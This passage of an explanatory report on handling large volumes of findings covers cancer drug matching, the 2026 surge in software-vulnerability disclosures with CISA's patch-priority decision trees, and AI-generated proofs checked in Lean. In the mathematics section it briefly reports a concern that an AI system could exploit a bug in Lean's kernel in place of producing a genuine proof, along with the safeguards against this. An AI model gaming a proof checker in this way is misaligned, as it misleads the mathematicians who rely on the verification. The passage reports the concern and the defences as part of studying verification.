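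For a tumour with both an altered *HER2* gene and a high number of mutations, the board could consider a drug against HER2 or an immunotherapy. It weighed seven kinds of evidence, including the share of tumour DNA with the alteration, the patient's earlier treatments and the side effects of each drug. It also had to consider whether the growth signals in the tumour could weaken the immunotherapy. The trial's researchers write that one doctor or a simple list of drugs and mutations is often not enough for such choices.

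The problem is smaller for any one patient than for the whole catalogue. The 69 gene-guided drugs correspond to alterations in 45 genes, which form 990 possible pairs. As with drug interactions, a patient with two actionable genes has only one of those pairs. But researchers cannot run a good trial for every pair, so hers may be unstudied. A tumour with five actionable alterations has ten pairs, and if doctors could safely combine any of the five matching drugs, they would have 32 options, including no drug.

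### AI predictions for 71 million variants

AI has produced far more findings about genetic variants than any tumour board could discuss. AlphaMissense, a model Google DeepMind released in 2023, scored all 71 million possible *missense* variants, which are single-letter changes in DNA that replace one building block of a protein with another. It classified 89% of them as likely harmful or likely harmless, while human experts had classified only about 0.1%.

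Nobody appears to have counted how many of these predictions have changed a treatment, but the share is probably tiny. Doctors rarely act on a variant until experts have classified it, and by 2023 experts had classified roughly 80,000, equal to about one in 900 of those the model scored. The share that changed a treatment must be much lower, because many classified variants are harmless and many harmful ones have no matching drug.

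Doctors often know that a mutation is harmful but have no drug that targets it. Volders and colleagues found alterations in the gene *TP53* in 46% of their patients, more than in any other gene. *TP53* was also the most commonly mutated gene in tumours for which Memorial Sloan Kettering's researchers found little or no prospect of a matched drug. Better predictions of which *TP53* mutations are harmful would not have given those patients a treatment, but a drug that worked against many of these mutations could make thousands of existing predictions relevant to treatment at once.

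The predictions can matter sooner for inherited variants. Some ovarian and breast cancers respond to drugs called PARP inhibitors if the patient has a harmful variant in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*. If her variant is so rare that nobody has studied it, a prediction can help experts decide whether it is harmful, though laboratories treat such predictions as one piece of evidence among several. A computer can look up the prediction for her variant without anyone reading the other 71 million.

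### Whether a closer match helps

A drug that matches a patient's mutation may not improve the patient's life. Trials of choosing drugs by mutation have had mixed results. SHIVA, an early trial that used such drugs outside their approved purposes, found no delay in cancer growth compared with standard treatment. A later trial, MOSCATO-01, met its goal.

ROME randomly assigned 400 patients to a matched treatment or to standard care. Tumours shrank substantially in 17.5% of the matched group and 10% of the standard-care group. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was slightly longer with matching, at 3.5 months compared with 2.8. But after a year, 22% of the matched group were alive with no cancer growth, compared with 8.3% of the standard-care group. Matching seems to have helped a minority of patients a lot and most patients little or not at all.

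The matched group did not live significantly longer, with a median survival of 9.1 months compared with 7.9 months for standard care. More than half of the standard-care group later switched to a matched treatment, which could have hidden a benefit. ROME also excluded patients whose newly found alteration already had a drug approved for their cancer, so it mostly tested less established matches and provides little evidence about the best ones.

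The quality of the evidence behind a match seems to matter more than having a match at all. In the SAFIR02-BREAST trial, only patients whose alterations ranked in the top two tiers of a European evidence scale benefited from matched treatment. Adding weaker matches to a catalogue therefore gives a tumour board more to discuss without necessarily helping patients. A patient with a weak match also needs to hear how weak the evidence is, so her explanation includes one more consideration than that of a patient with a well-tested match.

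In the Dutch results, patients who received a treatment guided by their genetic findings survived for a median of 405 days, compared with 309 for those who had an actionable finding but no such treatment. However, their advantage over patients who received other cancer drugs was only 11% and not statistically significant. The hospital did not assign treatments at random, and healthier patients may have been more likely to receive a matched drug.

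Of the 454 patients whom Volders and colleagues could follow, only 23% had received the treatment that a board recommended. When doctors did not follow the recommendation, it was because they chose another course in 27% of cases, no trial was within reach in 21%, and the patient deteriorated rapidly in 12%. A patient who is too ill to travel may need to consider only the distance to the hospital.

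## Software flaws in 2026: a hundred thousand disclosures and the choice of what to patch

The Italian tumour board discussed about seven patients a week. The people who look after an organisation's computers face hundreds of newly published software flaws a day and have to work out which ones call for action. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to read private files. A published vulnerability usually receives a numbered entry in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and each entry is a finding. Anyone who runs the affected software can install the correction (the *patch*) immediately, schedule it for a routine update, or leave the flaw alone.

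### Twice as many disclosures as in 2025

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by the afternoon of November 13. That averages about 316 a day, up from 132 a day in 2025. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both totals already exceeded a September forecast of 96,000 entries by the end of December, which Greig (2026) reported in *Google*.

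Josh Bressers of VulnCheck sees AI-assisted searching as the main cause. Many separate researchers and companies do most of this searching. By November 9, VulnCheck had credited only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, to the AI company Anthropic, which runs a well-known search programme, Project Glasswing.

In May, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had produced 23,019 findings through Glasswing. Only 126 of them had become published entries in the catalogue when Garrity (2026) checked after the end of June for *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and software makers may still be working on others, so disclosures could keep rising for some time even if AI systems found nothing new. Most users of the software have nothing to decide until its maker confirms a flaw and issues a patch.

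### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have *exploited*, meaning used against real targets. Garrity studied the 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026. The earliest evidence of exploitation came from 79 sources, including VulnCheck's own decoys, vulnerable machines it puts online to see who attacks them.

The number of newly exploited flaws was 10% higher than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Exploited flaws therefore fell to 1.4% of disclosures, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of disclosure, close to the equivalent figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

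Garrity also looked up 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, and one of the 126 from Glasswing. He concludes that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be attacked than others.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the general rate of 1.4% divides exploited flaws of any age, many of them years old, by new disclosures. Roughly 35,000 flaws were disclosed in the first half of 2026, and the 200 that attackers used within a month were about 0.6% of them. AI-found flaws were exploited more often than that, perhaps because researchers point AI at widely used software, or because some of those flaws had been public for longer. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

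The number of exploited flaws can also grow while their percentage stays steady. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck still put the share of flaws exploited at about 1.4% in November. If that share holds for the year's first 100,000 disclosures, about 1,400 of them were exploited, up from 495 in the first half.

### Why Google's count rose faster

The findings in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) are more worrying. Greig reports that the group counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives the monthly averages as 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026. That is an increase of about 70%, though her article describes it as almost 100%.

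The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a list of exploited flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions up to November 27, compared with 224 for 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Flaws of any age with new evidence of exploitation, January to June | Up 10% on the previous half-year |
| Garrity | Flaws exploited within 31 days of disclosure | Roughly level |
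| Woollacott, on Google's figures | Flaws both disclosed and exploited, January to August | Up about 70% on the 2025 monthly average |
| KBY Technologies | Flaws that CISA added to its list, January to November | Up 45% on 2025 |

These figures can all be right. Google's period includes July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month, and VulnCheck's ends just before. VulnCheck's count is also broader. A third of its entries are flaws in the software that runs websites, many of them in small add-ons. Google combines its own research with public reports it considers reliable, and its Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in a review of 2025 that the group's tracking may not cover every case. A smaller count like Google's can rise quickly while a broader one hardly changes.

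The claim that only a few findings matter depends mainly on how the number of exploited flaws compares with the number disclosed. Greig cites a CISA figure of more than 67,000 new entries by late September, a monthly rate nearly twice the 2025 average. On Google's figures, exploited flaws have therefore multiplied almost as fast as disclosed ones. VulnCheck's first-half study is the best evidence that exploited flaws grow much more slowly, but Garrity himself warns that it is too early to tell, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

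Google's figures also show that most of the increase in exploited flaws came from those attacked after a patch was available. Flaws exploited before a patch existed rose from eight a month to 11, while those exploited afterward rose from two or three a month to about seven. Defenders can prevent some of these later attacks by patching sooner.

All the counts are tiny compared with 100,000 disclosures. Google's 141 flaws come to about four a week, few enough for one person to read about each, but it is hard to know which four of that week's disclosures they are.

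### From four answers to one outcome

In 2022 CISA published a decision tree for choosing which flaws to fix first, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). As CISA (2022) explains, an analyst settles four questions about a flaw:

- Have attackers used it, has someone only published a working method, or neither?
- Could an attacker reliably automate its use against many targets?
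- Would it give an attacker partial or total control of the software?
- Would the effect on the organisation's essential work and on the public be low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. *Track* means fixing the flaw in a routine update. A variant that CISA marks with an asterisk adds closer monitoring. *Attend* means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and *Act* means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

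Suppose two county hospitals use the same appointment software, and a researcher discloses a flaw in it. Someone has published a working way to exploit the flaw, but nobody seems to have used it yet. An attacker would have to log in first, so the attack can't be automated, but it would give the attacker complete control of the software. The software supports the hospitals' essential work but isn't essential itself, and a failure could harm some patients, so the effect is medium. The table shows the same flaw as circumstances change.

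| Situation | Exploitation | Automatable | Control | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw becomes public | Method published | No | Total | Medium | Track, with closer monitoring |
| Attackers start using it | Active | No | Total | Medium | Attend |
| A second flaw lets outsiders log in | Active | Yes | Total | Medium | Act |

The hospitals' computer staff can explain each outcome with the same four considerations whether the catalogue has ten entries or ten million, because the decision tree doesn't depend on other flaws, except the few that might combine with the one being assessed. Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 18 lead to Track and only four to Act. Act always requires evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

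Sometimes two considerations are enough to decide. If nobody has exploited a flaw or published a way to do so, and its effect would be low or medium, the outcome is Track, whatever the other two answers are.

Organizations may need to respond differently to the same flaw, just as people with different thresholds made different choices from the same storm forecast. For example, attackers may be exploiting a flaw that gives them total control, but be unable to automate the attack. A library can track the flaw if the effect there would be low, while a water company must act if the effect would be high.

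CISA designed these explanations to be short, so their length doesn't prove that other facts don't matter. Two flaws with the same four answers get the same outcome even if attackers are ten times as likely to exploit one of them next. A longer decision tree might separate the two, but staff would have to answer more questions about every flaw.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

In June 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to follow a related decision tree with deadlines. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the tree, which has four questions with two possible answers each, giving 16 combinations. The questions are whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine from a public network, whether attackers could automate an attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. Depending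 on the answers, the agency must patch within three, 14 or 60 days, or can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. In the three most serious combinations, it must also check whether someone has already broken in.

An agency has to answer only the question about its own machine. CISA publishes the other three answers for every entry in the catalogue, according to the order, *BOD 26-04* (2026). An agency can record once that a machine is reachable from the internet and reuse that answer for every flaw that affects that machine.

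As with the calcium scan in the statin decision, one fact can outweigh another or make no difference. If a flaw isn't on the list but attackers could automate its use to gain total control, the agency has three days if outsiders can reach the machine and 60 if they can't. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can therefore change its deadline by taking a system off the internet. But if a flaw is on the list, resists automation and gives only partial control, the deadline is 14 days whether or not outsiders can reach the machine.

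FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to match the agencies' rules by December 7.

### Two minor flaws and one serious problem

The second flaw in the hospitals' software removes the login requirement that limited attackers' use of the first, and so changes the first flaw's outcome from Attend to Act. Judged by itself, the second flaw could wait for a routine update. Nobody has used it or published a method for doing so, and it gives an attacker only limited control, so its outcome would be Track even if an attacker could automate its use.

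Security staff call such combinations *chaining*. In its guide, CISA tells analysts to consider them when deciding whether attackers could automate an attack, because a barrier no longer counts if attackers can get round it through another unpatched flaw. For the hospitals, chaining adds a fifth consideration to the explanation. The longer explanation also shows a possible shortcut, since fixing the second flaw would restore the barrier and return the first to Attend.

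Finding the combination takes more work than explaining it. As with drugs, the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of flaws, but most pairs are harmless, often because the flaws are in unrelated systems. An analyst assessing a new flaw can narrow the search by looking only for flaws that would remove a particular barrier.

Federal agencies may be more likely to miss such combinations if they rely on CISA's published answers, because one answer about automation for the whole government cannot reflect which other flaws a particular agency has left unpatched. The order also saves work by letting agencies put off patching low-risk flaws until the next upgrade, but as disclosures multiply, agencies accumulate more postponed flaws that an attacker might combine.

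### When the patch does the damage

A patch changes working software and sometimes breaks it. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, link them to the rush to patch. The outages may not all have had the same cause, but large batches of changes make failures more likely. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release. If each fix had a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking something an organisation relied on, installing them all would carry a 46% chance of at least one failure.

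The decision should account for the risk of an outage, using the same threshold rule as for frost protection. Suppose a patch costs a hospital $2,000 in staff time to install, and a successful attack through the flaw would cost $1 million. The hospital should install the patch if the chance of such an attack is above 0.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that the patch causes a $500,000 outage, the expected cost of patching rises from $2,000 to $7,000, and the threshold rises to 0.7%. Flaws with a chance of attack between 0.2% and 0.7% are then no longer worth patching.

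Analysts using CISA's 2022 decision tree record how hard a patch would be to apply, including whether it would require exceptional downtime, but this does not change the flaw's priority. Leaving it out of the tree keeps the tree short and lets analysts compare flaws by danger alone. Someone at the hospital still has to weigh that danger against the risk of cancelled appointments.

Waiting a few days to patch can be worthwhile because other organisations will discover whether the patch works, but attackers may move faster. In February 2026, a company disclosed a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI agent had found without human direction. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more within a week. Anyone who waited a fortnight to patch would have given all six groups time to attack.

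### A hundred thousand small decisions

Even short explanations add up when someone needs hundreds of them a day. In August 2026 there were 10,740 disclosures, or about 346 a day. At five minutes each, working through the four questions for all of them would take 29 hours a day. But organisations run only a fraction of the world's software, and a computer can match new disclosures against a list of what an organisation has installed. If 2% of the disclosures affected its software, the organisation would have about seven a day to work through, which would take 35 minutes.

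One decision can also cover many flaws. When a software maker fixes 50 flaws in one update, a customer usually installs all of it or none, and one serious flaw is reason enough to install it. The customer then doesn't need to hear about the other 49, unless she wants to know what the update might break. So the number of decisions depends more on how makers package patches than on how many flaws researchers find.

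Once the answers are available, software can work out a deadline from CISA's table without anyone's help. Installing the patches is harder to automate. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, as Hendrix and Faler report. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours to work out what is affected, a day to save evidence and install critical patches, and three days to produce a report on any break-in. The reason for starting that work may take one sentence. (AI-written code brings a similar problem, with people having to approve more changes than they can properly consider.)

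### Relevant in hindsight, relevant in advance

Attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws, but nobody has a full list of those flaws when they become public. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how long evidence of exploitation took to appear for each of the 495 flaws in the study.

| When evidence of exploitation appeared | Flaws |
|---|---|
| By the day of disclosure | 116 |
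| 1 to 31 days later | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 |
| More than a year later | 148 |

Fewer than a quarter of these flaws had evidence of exploitation on the day they were disclosed. A defender who patched only after seeing such evidence would leave the rest open to the first attacks. The median time from disclosure to evidence fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Even current exploitation is hard to establish. Attackers used 61 of the flaws against VulnCheck's decoys, but only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. For a federal agency, the official answer to whether attackers had used the other 49 was no. If a flaw gives total control of a machine that outsiders can reach but is hard to exploit automatically, that answer extends the deadline from three days to 14. CISA acknowledges in its guide that such an answer reflects only what people know at the time and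 does not predict future exploitation, and it advises analysts to record when they gave it.

Defenders can try to predict which flaws attackers will choose. Suppose attackers will eventually use 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, and a prediction method flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 1,260 flaws that attackers will use and 4,930 that they won't. Defenders would then have about 6,200 flaws to patch promptly, which is far fewer than 100,000 but more than four times the 1,400 they could identify in hindsight. They would also miss 140 flaws that attackers will use.

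As disclosures multiply, the gap widens between the flaws attackers use and the flaws defenders have reason to patch in advance. If researchers disclosed a million flaws and attackers still used only 1,400, the same method would raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, and defenders would have reason to patch about eight times as many flaws as before. To keep that number from growing, the method would have to become more selective as fast as disclosures increased.

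A patch can be worth installing even if nobody ever attacks the flaw, so a false alarm is not necessarily a mistake.

Unlike frost, attackers can respond to what defenders do. If most organisations leave a certain kind of flaw until the next upgrade, attackers have a reason to look for it. When defenders patch a flaw promptly, attackers may give up on it, so it never appears among the exploited ones. Only one of Glasswing's 126 published flaws had come under attack when Garrity checked. The others may never have been dangerous, or enough people may have patched them in time, and a count of exploited flaws can't show which.

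## AI-generated mathematics: short statements, long proofs

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so someone who wants to use a theorem can rely on a short statement of it, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. Software flaws are harder to judge, because nobody can be sure on the day a flaw becomes public whether attackers will use it.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

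On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased AI model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

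OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at the frontier. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the count covers only errors found in four days.

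Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete machine-checked proof at 42%. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had one. The true share is probably a little lower, because some of the code proves less than the paper does. For example, one manuscript gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. About 38 of 290 theorems have this kind of gap, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof-checking program Lean. If the same proportion holds throughout, a little over a third of the results have a machine-checked proof of their main theorem.

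### What a proof checker does

Lean also checked the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps to check by hand.

To use Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. For example, the statement might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, a whole number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof is that if *m* is *a* + *a* and *n* is *b* + *b*, then *m* + *n* is (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). Lean checks this rearrangement against the laws of addition, which follow from a few *axioms*, the basic assumptions of mathematics.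 If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a definition is the one people intended. If the definition of "even" allowed fractions, 3 would count as even because it is 1.5 + 1.5. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number is even, and that proof would contain no faulty step. To catch the mistake, a reader has to look at the definition.

The checker can also be faulty. Lean relies on a small program, the *kernel*, to decide whether to accept a proof, and the number of errors found in kernels rose sharply in 2026. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such an error instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual safeguard is to check the proof with several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share an error. Breitner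 also built a kernel that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), warns that errors could remain in the software that turns this kernel into a running program, so a second version uses different software for that step.

### Nine lines and 199 pages

The most celebrated result in OpenAI's release is about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. The function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and mathematicians want to know which inputs make it zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, every such input has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip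 of any fixed width.

The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes only nine lines. Those lines use the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how mathematicians added that definition and then used it to prove familiar facts, for example that the function equals π²/6 at 2 and is never zero when the real part of its input is 1 or more. If the definition were wrong, at least one of these proofs would probably have failed, and someone who uses the theorem doesn't have to repeat them.

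Someone counting primes needs only one number from the theorem, the exponent 7/8. The number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. There are about 5.5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the theorem limits the error in the estimate to roughly 10⁷⁰.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of an even stronger theorem, the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It lowers the exponent from 7/8 to 1/2 and the error in the example from 10⁷⁰ to about 10⁴⁰. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only a four-page note and Lean code. The code has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

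Checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code. They also put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several kernels accepted the proof. Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and no extra assumptions.

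Someone deciding whether to rely on the Riemann hypothesis therefore needs to know only three things: what it states, that experts have vetted the definitions, and that independent checkers have accepted the proof. The same three would be enough if the proof were one page long. A shortened version of Alpöge's proof was available by 25 November, and people who use the theorem didn't have to relearn anything.

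The second consideration makes everyone depend on the quality of the shared library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour translating much more mathematics into code but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The third also takes work. According to Xena, by 12 November nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's October release.

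Even a historic theorem may make no difference to a decision. Suppose a programmer needs a 1,024-bit prime number for an encryption key. The usual test checks a candidate against random numbers, and a candidate that isn't prime passes 40 of these checks less than once in a trillion trillion times. In 1990 the mathematician Eric Bach showed that checking a fixed list of numbers would give certainty if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis were true. Alpöge proved that form too. But for a number of this size the list has about a million entries, and using it would protect the programmer only against an error that will almost certainly never happen, so she should keep using the random test. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October result either, because the random tests are already fast.

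### When one theorem rests on another

The three considerations are enough when the code contains everything the proof relies on. Alpöge's code has only one direct dependency, Mathlib, so a reader doesn't have to check which other new results it uses. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts have no such code, and a reader who trusts one of them may unknowingly be trusting several others.

The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is an example. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript extends this answer to solutions in fractions, and it uses two other new results from the same release. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed those two results. Anyone who wanted to rely on the answer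 then had to consider whether each of three manuscripts had been confirmed.

Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result and so depend on it in turn. If a cited paper is wrong, the papers that rely on it can fail too, as the withdrawals show. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two were withdrawn as well because they used the same construction. People who had read only the statements of those two papers would have had no warning.

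Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, that he now assumes any proof that comes directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. This is reasonable for a single result, since only three of the 722 October manuscripts had to be withdrawn in the first few days. But if other manuscripts failed independently at that rate, an argument that relied on 20 of them would have an 8% chance of including at least one that failed. The real risk could be higher, because some errors take longer to find, or lower for papers with machine-checked proofs.

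A stronger theorem can sometimes remove the need for an earlier proof. Alpöge's code also covers the *Dirichlet L-functions*, close relatives of the zeta function, which the October paper dealt with too. If the four papers that cite the October result use only its statement, they no longer need the 199 pages, because the November theorem implies the same statement. Mathematicians had long used the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way, proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" without having a proof of the hypothesis. Once Alpöge had proved it, those theorems no longer needed that condition.

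This works only for papers that use the statement. A paper that borrows a technique from inside the 199 pages still needs those pages.

### What to work on, teach or fund

A mathematician choosing a research problem is making a different decision from someone who wants to use a theorem. She needs to know whether the method would work on other problems, which other results it connects, and whether an AI system is about to solve the problem she has in mind. She can't learn any of this from the theorem's statement.

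Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gives some evidence of what mathematicians look for. It collected short signed responses in the days after the October release. Xiaolei Wu turned first to group theory, the study of symmetry, and found that the model had solved almost all the major open problems in his field. Henry Wilton named three problems he cared about and said there were at least ten more. He hadn't yet looked at any of the proofs in detail and expected checking and digesting them all to take months.

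Tim Santens singled out the zeta result, which he had thought of as science fiction. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University also singled it out, saying in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for it, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

These mathematicians could recognise the important results from their statements because they already knew which problems were famous and how long people had been stuck on them. Roman Sauer instead noticed a favourite technique of his, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from *ergodic theory*, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The technique and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be farther apart.

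Sauer's discovery could affect what a professor teaches. A technique that solves two very different problems is a good candidate for a graduate course. This one does not appear in the statement of either theorem, so someone had to recognise it in the proofs.

The reactions are a weak guide to which results will prove important, because the contributors chose to write in and most had only a day or two to look at hundreds of papers. If they noticed mainly famous problems, it may be because they didn't have time to judge anything besides fame.

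A later example shows that one theorem can matter to different people for different reasons. The time needed to multiply two large matrices (tables of numbers) grows roughly as their width raised to some power. In October OpenAI's model proved that this power is at most 9/4, and in late November OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. A programmer who wants to know how much faster multiplication could become needs only that number. Aaronson was more surprised that anyone could prove the power is greater than 2. He had expected this to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, and he now thinks a proof of that conjecture is not far off. A researcher deciding whether to spend five years on P ≠ NP would care most that a method for proving the power is greater than 2 exists.

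Methods can sometimes be explained briefly too. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper proves a new *sieve*, a tool for estimating how many numbers in a set have a given property, and describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That is enough for another number theorist to decide whether to read further. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had explained the proof by 19 October. This took them at most 13 days. Many of the other proofs had no such explanation, and one team working through all 372 problems at 13 days each would need about 13 years.

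The proof of the full hypothesis is harder to explain. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a working guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The second version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 more specific claims but does not fully prove any of them. The whole proof had already passed computer checks by then, so the guide does not add to confidence that the theorem is true. But researchers who want to use the ideas elsewhere need the guide, and it was still getting longer.

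Funders have to choose which of these explanations to pay for. OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results from AI. The organisers will have to decide which results count as major, probably before anyone has understood most of the proofs.

### Verified but not understood

Some mathematicians object to choosing explanations by their use in decisions, because they want to understand mathematics for its own sake. Nicholas Williams wrote in his reaction to the October release that mathematicians had certainly learnt many new facts from it, but that human understanding must always be the end goal. He added that mathematicians have to work out which conjectures are good as well as solve problems. On this view, solving a famous problem has mattered mainly because people came to understand something new in the process, which doesn't happen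 when a proof settles the question but nobody understands it.

Not all mathematicians put understanding first. Hales writes that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. Lean's checks serve that aim even when no one can explain the proof.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that understanding matters in all of science. It assumes for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate than human researchers, so its case doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. In the paper's terms, a finding is *verified* once someone has checked it by methods that researchers accept, such as a replication or a formal proof. It is *understood* only if people in the field can also explain, defend and challenge it, and have the skills to keep doing so. Someone who checks a proof line by line may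 learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

They give three reasons for wanting people to understand findings. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets people notice and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they rely on. Finally, people who don't understand what they are using cannot really decide together what to do with it. The first reason is the hardest to reconcile with explaining only what a decision needs. The other two could be seen as reasons to prepare for decisions nobody has had to make yet.

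Science already depends on specialists, and few people can explain everything they use. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a person who relies on someone else's expertise still has someone to question. They compare AI proofs with the 1970s computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The computer checked more cases than any person could, but people had designed the strategy and understood the program. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that anyone understands.

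Heidari and Mohseni don't expect people to explain everything. They propose that papers state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether the argument relies on results that nobody understands. Researchers should give priority to explaining three groups of findings:

- those whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse
- those that many other findings depend on
- those that affect judgements about which questions matter and what results mean for people

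By this rule, mathematicians in October should have started with results such as the zeta theorem, which other papers already cited, and the two results behind the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Machine-checked theorems are very unlikely to be wrong, so for them the number of other problems a method might help with seems a better guide than the harm a mistake would do. That number is hard to estimate before someone has understood the method, so people will sometimes explain less useful proofs first.

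### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

People can use a verified finding while others work on understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, and point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Doctors still use lithium without one. A number theorist can likewise use the Riemann hypothesis today without waiting for Rubinstein to finish his guide. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that explaining results that already work takes time away from finding new ones.

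But people can have the short explanation a decision needs without understanding the proof, and they may come to understand only a small share of the results. Suppose AI systems produced 722 sound manuscripts a month and experts could explain 20 of them. After a year, people would understand 240 of the 8,664 manuscripts, or less than 3%. Every theorem could still have a short statement and a certificate from Lean, and anyone who needed a theorem could use it safely.

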